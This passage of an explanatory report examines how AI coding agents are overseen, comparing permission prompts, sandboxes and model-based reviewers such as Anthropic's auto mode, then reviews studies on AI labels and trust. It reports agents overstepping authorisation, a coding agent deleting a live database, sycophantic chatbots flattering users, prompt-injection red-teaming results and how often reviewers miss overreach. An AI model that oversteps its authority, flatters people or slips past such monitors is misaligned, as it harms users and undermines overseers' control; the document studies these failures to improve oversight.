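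An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, which would have applied from August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An assistant that writes routine emails to customers would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

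### Why fewer prompts might be safer

Critics of frequent prompts accept that users know best what they meant, but doubt that users still apply that knowledge to the fiftieth prompt of the day. Gomes and McPeak make this argument in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. They argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repetition, so asking too often itself creates a safety problem. Wang and colleagues defend human approval but agree that it is a burden. They estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the programmer's other work.

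A small calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the share of wrong actions that users refuse and *c* the cost of one interruption. Leaving aside right actions that users refuse by mistake, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of €2,000, and that each prompt takes up 20 cents' worth of the user's time. If users refuse half of the wrong actions, each prompt saves €1 on average, well above the value of the time it takes. If they refuse only one in twenty, it saves 10 cents, which is half the value of that time. The case for asking therefore depends on users refusing a large enough share of wrong actions. Critics argue that this share falls as designers add prompts, so each extra prompt makes users less likely to stop a harmful action when another prompt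 appears.

Usage data fit this account. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, but paid testers in a study Anthropic commissioned also let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe users of OpenAI's Codex who become frustrated and switch to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. Claude Code has a comparable mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those users may be working in isolated test environments, where the mode does little harm, but a strict default has left the others with no protection.

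### Sandboxes, undo and a second model

The alternative is to let most actions run without confirmation, under other safeguards, and save the user's attention for the rest. A sandbox can do this because its limits apply whatever the intent behind a command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes one that limits file and network access while the agent runs commands on the user's own machine. If the sandbox blocks the network, a mistaken command can't send private data out, and nobody has to approve the command.

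But a sandbox protects only what lies outside it. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly broad limits that let it write to the live system during a development task. Tight limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that users must configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network breaks the isolation. An agent that writes to customers, for example, needs network access.

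Undo lets people correct an agent's action afterward instead of approving it beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in a project folder without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review changes later. An email program that held each message for ten minutes would give the manager a similar chance to reconsider, but this helps only if something alerts the manager to the error in that time.

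Actions that fall outside the sandbox can go to automated review, in which a second model checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Trębacz and colleagues show the effect of sandboxing and review together in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. They report that sessions generally stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

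That greatly reduces how much people have to pay attention to, but it isn't yet a measure of safety, because the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions should have been stopped. A 99% approval rate is as hard to interpret when a model does the approving as when a person does.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Anthropic's March post gives error rates for auto mode, which sorts actions before reviewing them. Reading, searching and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews most other actions, including typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder. Narrow permissions that users have granted still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.

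The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files or web pages the agent has read, because they may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

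The classifier then judges whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order to fix it.

Auto mode reviews actions in two stages. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. Only if the first judgement is to block does the model reason through the case at length, and the second judgement then decides whether the action is blocked. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to decide.

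Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real calls by its own employees. The overreaching actions were 52 real cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third set was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
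| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through some of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. The full system accepts 99.6% of harmless actions and 17% of overreaching ones, a discrimination of about 83 points. This is a strong result, but the margin of error is wide because the sample had only 52 overreaching actions. The system accepted about nine of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that someone noticed, so nobody knows how well the classifier catches overreach that everyone overlooks.

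In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as approval to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses are errors about what the user meant, and the case for confirmation rests on the idea that only the user can supply that information.

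A reviewer of this design also has a different job from the manager's, because it checks whether the agent's actions are authorised. If the manager had asked only for a draft, the reviewer should block the agent from sending the email. If the manager had asked the agent to send the price, sending €12,400 would be authorised, even though the number is wrong. The agent took that list price from a file the reviewer doesn't see, but the manager might remember that the contract price is higher.

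Later tests measured how well auto mode handles deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them overall at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held for attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had little to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer made a clearer difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by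 the time Anthropic published it.

### From option to default

Auto mode began as a research preview that users had to turn on. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still described asking before every file change and command as "a safe default". On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps, which brings automated review to people who aren't programmers. Users of recent versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode in the terminal and in a popular code editor, unless they or their employer have chosen otherwise.

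Auto mode weakens one of Wang and colleagues' arguments. In April they reported that none of the 21 systems used a model to check actions against the user's request, and they took this as the industry's judgment on such checks. Auto mode does something very close to that, and it has since gone from a preview to the default. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. By late April, most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company ran under Auto-review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an obedience test of whether the model respects Auto-review. Wang and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on what companies do, and the 17% miss rate supports the one about missing information.

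Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To follow that advice, users must spot these changes before the agent makes them, because the classifier may approve them without showing a prompt.

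## Does knowing that AI produced something change what people accept?

Suppose the email quoting €12,400 is labeled at the top as written by an AI. The customer might think less of the email and still put the figure in the budget. A label can change perception (what people think of an output or its source) without changing influence (what they then believe or do, including whether they accept the output). A label that only lowers people's opinion of AI output won't reduce over-trust, and one that changes acceptance may still not help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

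Many label studies measure only perception, because ratings are easy to collect. Most of the evidence also comes from people who read or watch content, as the customer does. The studies closest to the manager's position are of programmers who review code.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues measured both perception and influence in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The 2,610 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a personal dispute they had been through, such as one about excluding somebody. The researchers made the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, sycophantic (prone to flattery and agreement) by instructing it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

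A banner stayed above the chat throughout. Each participant saw one of four versions:

- no banner
- "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a notice that the chatbot is AI, with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, whether their own behaviour in the dispute had been right or wrong, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. Their answers about the dispute measure the chatbot's influence, because someone who accepts its flattery will feel more in the right and less inclined to make amends.

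The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Most participants probably knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them little new information. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, with a Cohen's *d* between −0.11 and −0.18. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, and it differs from the *d′* used earlier for sensitivity. The warnings also made the chatbot seem less objective and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But neither warning detectably changed how sure people were of being in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

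Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues publicly registered a *d* of 0.15 as the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful. At that size, the average person in one group scores higher than about 56% of the other group, compared with 50% if the label has no effect. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful effect on influence only if the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, stayed below 0.15 in the helpful direction. They would count it as working if the whole interval lay on the helpful side of zero. In the table, positive numbers mean that the banner helped.

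| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warning about flattery | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warning about flattery and harm | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that any banner worked. But only two of the six results, both about making amends, clearly meet the standard for having no meaningful effect. A third is on the boundary after rounding, and the other three are consistent with a small benefit.

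The gap between the warnings' effects on perception and on influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which is statistically significant, and people's certainty of being in the right by 0.09, which isn't. These effects are too close in size to show that the warning changed one and not the other. The gap is clearer for making amends, where the same warning had an estimated effect of almost zero. None of these effects is large enough for a banner to protect people much.

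Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that a warning changes how people reason about the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Their data fit this, since neither warning detectably reduced those feelings. They also cite older research in which flattery influenced people who had recognised it as insincere. The second is that people believe a general warning but assume it applies to others. The experiment didn't test this, but a warning tied to the user's own conversation could be used to test it. The third is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. If that were the main cause, the warned groups should have become more susceptible to the advice, but the table shows little sign of this.

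The result may not apply to a wrong price. People have a personal reason to believe they behaved well in an argument, but the manager has no such reason to believe the price is €12,400. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices such as "may make mistakes" are equally weak against false statements, which their experiment didn't cover.

### Labels on persuasive messages

People who already know they are using a chatbot can't learn much from a notice that it is one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on readers who didn't know the source. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a short message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one naming a human policy expert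 as the source, and the rest saw no label. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference to this increase, which was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label reduced persuasion at all, it probably did so by less than a fifth. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

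Older readers were a partial exception. For them, messages with the AI label were about 3 points less persuasive than messages with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues examined five personal characteristics, including age, education and experience with AI, and found a difference only for age, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about over-trust. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers who changed their minds had not necessarily accepted anything false. They also chose policies on which few people hold firm views and used arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. They expect that a label might matter more for messages that sound personal, which appeal to readers partly because they believe a human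 is speaking.

### Warnings on faked confessions

A label ought to matter more for video than for a written argument, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a fabricated confession is no evidence that the person did anything. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on fabricated confessions, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake.

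The warning reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it. In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 47.1% of those who saw the warning. The share was 10.4% in a comparison group that watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. Relative to that group, the warning removed about half of the video's influence. In the third experiment, the warning lowered the share from 87.5% to 56.0%.

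Some of those participants may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at people who said afterwards that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 53.8% of them still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third, 50.0% still relied on it to conclude that the influencer had eaten meat.

The second experiment also tested a vaguer notice, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It lowered the share of people who relied on the video to 62.5%, but had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was fake. This pattern is the reverse of the chatbot result. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that the notice made people doubt video in general, and they advise against using such notices for that reason.

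Each group had only about 35 to 60 people in the second and third experiments, so the percentages are rough. The official and the influencer were also invented characters. Participants may have judged them as they would characters in a film, who can seem guilty even when viewers know the story is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If it explains part of the result, a warning on a deepfake of a real person might work better than the warnings in these experiments did. In a later study of a faked witness accusation, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also giving people reasons to doubt the witness did not make a warning more effective.

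A deepfake warning implies that the event in the video may never have happened, but an ordinary label saying that an AI wrote an email doesn't imply that a price quoted in it is wrong. The partial success of deepfake warnings is therefore weak evidence that the labels most agents would carry would work.

### Studies in which labels changed responses

Labels change some responses, and the clearest evidence on perception comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults, chosen to represent the British public, an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half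 did, and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy. Support for the policy didn't detectably differ between the two groups.

The experiment can't show whether this is another gap between perception and influence, because everyone read the article and the researchers measured support only afterwards. Nobody knows whether the article persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, the label had no influence to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support before and after.

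The loss of perceived accuracy may also fade as people get used to AI. Before reading the article, half the participants saw a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. The results imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't seen the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had expected the explanation to make the loss larger. They ran the study in mid-2024, when 53% of those they asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure.

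Disclosing that AI helped make an ad can reduce clicks on it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, published as *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*. Ads that AI created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but disclosing the AI's involvement cut the click-through rate by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the labels were "AI-generated" and "AI-edited", and that the 31.5% figure comes from a field test.

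According to HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising*, the 31.5% figure compares the labelled AI ad with ads by human experts, not with the same AI ad unlabelled. If so, for every 100 clicks on an expert's ad, the labelled AI ad got about 69 and the unlabelled one up to 119, so the label itself would have reduced the ad's clicks by as much as 42%.

Another large dataset suggests that viewers react to AI ads even without a label. *AI in disguise* covers more than 16 billion ad views and 116 million clicks on a commercial platform. Ads with AI-made images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the AI-made images didn't look like AI. By contrast, ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* describes a test with 900 Americans in which four kinds of label on video ads did not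 appear to reduce the main measures of ad performance. MediaScience ran that test with its own AI video platform, so it has an interest in the result.

Ignoring an ad takes no effort, so even a mild dislike of AI can be enough to stop someone from clicking. Rejecting an agent's draft takes more effort, because the manager then has to write the email or ask for another draft. An ad also isn't a right or wrong answer, so a fall in clicks doesn't show that people have become better protected. It does show that labels can change behaviour, which readers might doubt if they looked only at the chatbot and policy experiments.

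### The average across 440 results

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. Most of these experiments compare AI with a human, often an expert, as the source of a service or a decision, so they cover much more than labels on content. On average, people responded less favourably to AI (*d* = −0.21).

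The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −0.29 to −0.14. It is narrow because so many results went into it, and it leaves little doubt that the average is below zero. The true effect in a new, comparable study would be expected to fall within the 95% prediction interval, which runs from −1.20 to 0.78. This interval is wide because the underlying effects vary a great deal between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. More studies would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reduce that variation.

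The prediction interval runs from a strong preference for the human to a strong preference for the AI. If the effects follow a bell curve, the true effect would favour the AI in about a third of new studies. An AI label can increase acceptance, as it did among the Greek teachers when the mark was too harsh. A company that adds a label because of the −0.21 average could find that its users become warier, don't react, or trust the output more.

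The average effect was −0.28 where the AI acted with extensive autonomy and −0.05 where its autonomy was limited, so people may be warier of an agent than of an assistant that only suggests. The average was also more negative in studies from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42) than in those from 2020 onwards (−0.12), and when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) rather than a non-expert (about zero). *Not all AI is created equal* also reports that effects shrink as studies come closer to real conditions. Only 67 of the 440 results were for actual behaviour, and their average was −0.14, which is not clearly different from zero.

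### Trust in the person who discloses

A label can also change what people think of the sender. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who didn't, even when they said they had used it only for proofreading. The effect was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it didn't disappear.

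Those experiments measure trust in a person, though people often cite them as evidence about AI labels. The customer might conclude from the label that the manager is lazy and still believe the price. The penalty also gives the manager a reason to leave the label off.

The same penalty has appeared in code review, where a colleague examines a programmer's proposed change before it joins the shared code. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The whole effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

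Butler and colleagues looked for the penalty among 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. In late 2025, each engineer reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note with each piece gave the programmer's rank and disclosed whether they had used AI. Disclosing AI use didn't detectably change ratings of the programmer's competence, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. But engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior programmer.

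The AI disclosure also made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or to the number of comments engineers left on it. More comments would have suggested closer checking. Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether engineers had seen the disclosure, so some may have missed it. At least some noticed, because in one set of written feedback, 28 of 238 responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses to the rest.

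### Labels on drafts and code awaiting approval

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) studied people who edited the abstracts of scientific papers, some written by humans and some by AI, before reviewers judged them. A manager who checks an agent's draft is in a similar position. When editors knew the source, reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.6% of the human ones, but the difference was not significant. Knowing the source made no significant difference to how confident the editors were in the text. The study found weak evidence that disclosing AI authorship changed how much people edited. More editing went with a higher chance of acceptance, so a label might improve a draft by prompting more editing, though the evidence for this falls short of the usual statistical standard.

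Code review comes closer to a confirmation step, because a proposed change normally waits until a reviewer approves or refuses it. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a human's change and 43.9% said they would block an AI's. The survey put these two questions side by side, with the human version first, which may have encouraged people to give different answers. The answers are also self-reports, and reviewers may behave differently when reviewing an actual change.

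In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files, all written by humans. Some passages had a highlighted label attributing them to an invented AI tool, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

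Participants looked at a passage of code for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage, but made no meaningful difference for very short ones. Eye movements didn't suggest that participants read labelled code more closely. People's eyes make shorter jumps between resting points when they read line by line than when they skim, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Even so, many participants said that they had reviewed AI code more thoroughly.

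The extra time might still have been useful. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the AI had done what it was asked to do. That is a sensible way to look for overreach, but it requires the prompt, not just an "AI-generated" label. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time led to better decisions.

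Individual reactions to the label also differed. Some participants expected mistakes in an AI's logic and concentrated on those, while others trusted its logic and looked for untidy code. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and said they gave labelled passages less attention unless they had time to spare. If some people become warier and others relax, a label can change many people's behaviour even though its average effect is near zero.

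Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labeled as the work of a human or an AI. On platforms such as GitHub, developers can accept such a revision with a single click, so the task closely resembles approving an agent's work. The label had no statistically supported effect on what developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

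Two smaller experiments did find effects. Huang and colleagues studied 37 students, who accepted code changes less often when a label attributed them to a machine. The difference was small, and the supposed author was an automatic repair tool that predated language models. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students as they checked and repaired AI-written code. Those who knew that an AI had written it did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. This is the most encouraging result for labels on code, but the group was small and its task was to find and fix faults. A reviewer with a queue of changes to approve has less time and more reason to finish each one quickly.

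None of these experiments tested a label when a user approves an agent's action, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. Singh and colleagues came closest, but their developers could read everything they were accepting and learned something new from the label. The manager would learn nothing new from "AI-generated" on a prompt such as "Send this email?", so the label would probably have as little effect as the plain notice above Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot, though this is a guess based on a different setting. To find out, an experimenter could show two groups the same approval prompts, add the label for only one group, and compare how many right and wrong emails each group sends.

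## Do labels help people tell good output from bad?

A label that changes what people accept reduces over-trust only if they reject a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label gives people a category but no evidence about the item itself. The label can still improve decisions in two ways. AI outputs may be wrong more often than outputs from other sources, in which case people who doubt everything from an AI will reject a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. The label may also prompt people to check the output, which may reveal mistakes.

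All the evidence on both comes from people reading posts, news and advice, much as the customer reads the email, rather than from people supervising agents.

### When origin predicts error

Suppose a company sends 1,000 price quotes. An AI agent writes 500 and gets 100 wrong, while staff write the other 500 and get 25 wrong. Customers who see an AI label don't check the quote but become 10 percentage points less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

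The agent wrote 80% of the wrong quotes (100 of 125) but only 46% of the right ones (400 of 875). Acceptance therefore falls by 8 points for wrong quotes and 4.6 points for right ones, and discrimination rises by 3.4 points. In general, if a label lowers acceptance of every labelled item by *k* points, discrimination changes by

*k* × (*w* − *r*),

where *w* is the share of wrong outputs that carry the label and *r* is the share of right outputs that carry it.

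This gain exists only because the agent is less reliable than the staff. If both made mistakes equally often, *w* would equal *r* and the label would not help. If the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff, the label would make customers' decisions worse, so a label that helps today could do harm as agents improve.

The manager can't benefit in this way, because the agent wrote every draft on the manager's screen. Every draft would carry the label, so *w* and *r* would both be 100%. A label can help the manager only by prompting a check.

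### Do people check, or just rely on the label?

To answer that, an experimenter has to test both true and false claims, with and without AI-generated content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, did this with images. In April 2025, they asked 1,354 adults in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, each with a caption and a realistic image. Half the images were AI-generated and half were not, and half the claims in each group were true. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

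One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image and on nothing else. For the remaining group, the labelling was wrong for a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues predicted how different responses to labels would affect accuracy. If labels made people think harder about whether posts were true, their answers would become more accurate, either for all posts or at least for labelled ones. If people took a label to mean "false" and no label to mean "true", they would do better on false claims with AI images and true claims with human-made images, and worse on the other two combinations.

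The results mostly fit the second pattern. People who saw labels rejected more false claims with AI images, but they also rejected more true claims with AI images and accepted more false claims with human-made ones. Only the expected improvement on true claims with human-made images did not clearly appear. The published statistical model implies roughly these acceptance rates for a typical participant and post, with discrimination calculated before rounding:

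| | No labels | Correct labels | A third of labelling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI images** | | | |
| True claims accepted | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claims accepted | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 29 points | 25 points | 27 points |
| **Human-made images** | | | |
| True claims accepted | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| False claims accepted | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| Discrimination | 7 points | 5 points | 5 points |

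For posts with AI images, correct labels lowered acceptance of false claims by about 5 points and acceptance of true claims by about 8. Sensitivity (d′), the standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 across the two groups with labels. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse at this, but there is no sign that labels helped.

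Even the intended benefit was small. In the raw answers, participants wrongly accepted 15.1% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 17.9% when it didn't. Without any labels, they already rejected more than half of the true claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Where doubting true news is the larger problem, a label that adds doubt makes it worse.

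The experiment may understate how much labels can help people judge claims on a real feed. Because half the claims with AI images were true, a label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and *w* equalled *r* by design. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. If realistic AI images of news events mostly accompany false claims, treating the label as a warning is a reasonable shortcut. But fact-checkers choose posts that look suspicious, so their sites don't show how often AI images accompany true claims elsewhere.

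Even so, about 76% of participants who had seen these labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. In earlier focus groups, one participant described relying on labels instead of checking, and liked them because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not".

### The implied truth effect

Labels can also change how people judge items without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings on news stories that fact-checkers had disputed in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In two online experiments, described by MIT News, 6,739 Americans saw true and false headlines laid out as on Facebook. When some false stories carried a warning, people assumed the other false stories had passed a check and rated them as more accurate. Adding "Verified" tags to the true stories removed this effect, presumably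 because people no longer took a missing tag to mean that a story had passed.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants accepted more false claims with human-made images, perhaps because they assumed that the platform labelled all false content, although the label was only about AI. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI fakes and away from ordinary photographs with misleading captions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

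Other experiments with images have found a similar spillover. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 participants evaluated political news posts. Labels lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true, and partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), which used Instagram-style posts in Germany, found that the spillover was about one-fifth the size of the label's direct effect. Seeing an image as authentic is different from believing the claim in the post, so neither spillover result shows that people believed more falsehoods.

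Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on news headlines. Where the effect does occur, explaining the labelling policy to participants may not prevent it. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the implied truth effect of warnings persists even after such an explanation.

This could make the EU's labelling exception for reviewed emails risky for the customer. If the manager only glances at the draft and sends it without a label, a customer used to seeing labels may assume from the missing label that a person wrote the email and checked the price.

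### Wrong and missing labels

Labelling errors weaken any connection between the label and whether the output is correct. In the example of the 1,000 quotes, suppose that a third of the agent's quotes lack a label and a third of the staff's quotes have one by mistake. The label would then appear on 60% of the wrong quotes and 49% of the right ones, and the gain in discrimination would fall from 3.4 points to 1.1. Missing labels alone would reduce the gain less. If 61% of the agent's quotes had a label, the share found in the platform audit described earlier, and none of the staff's did, the gain would be 2.1 points.

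Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants kept relying on the labels when a third of the labelling was wrong. That group accepted about 16% of false claims with AI images, the same as the group without labels, so the benefit had almost gone. The side effect seemed to remain, because they still accepted slightly more false claims with human-made images than the group without labels did. Overall sensitivity did not detectably differ between the groups with correct and faulty labelling.

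Participants were also poor at noticing the errors. When the researchers asked whether some AI images had lacked a label, 72% of the group with faulty labelling said yes, but so did 67% of the group in which every AI image was labelled. The question came just after an explanation that such errors can happen, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Most participants expected users who learned of mistakes to lose trust in labels, but these answers suggest that users often wouldn't know when one had occurred.

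A wrong label can also make an AI's advice seem more authoritative. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote three versions of the advice for each of eight money problems. The versions shared the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning, but each imitated the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or a member of an online forum. The 285 American participants saw correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, and rated the advice on ten scales.

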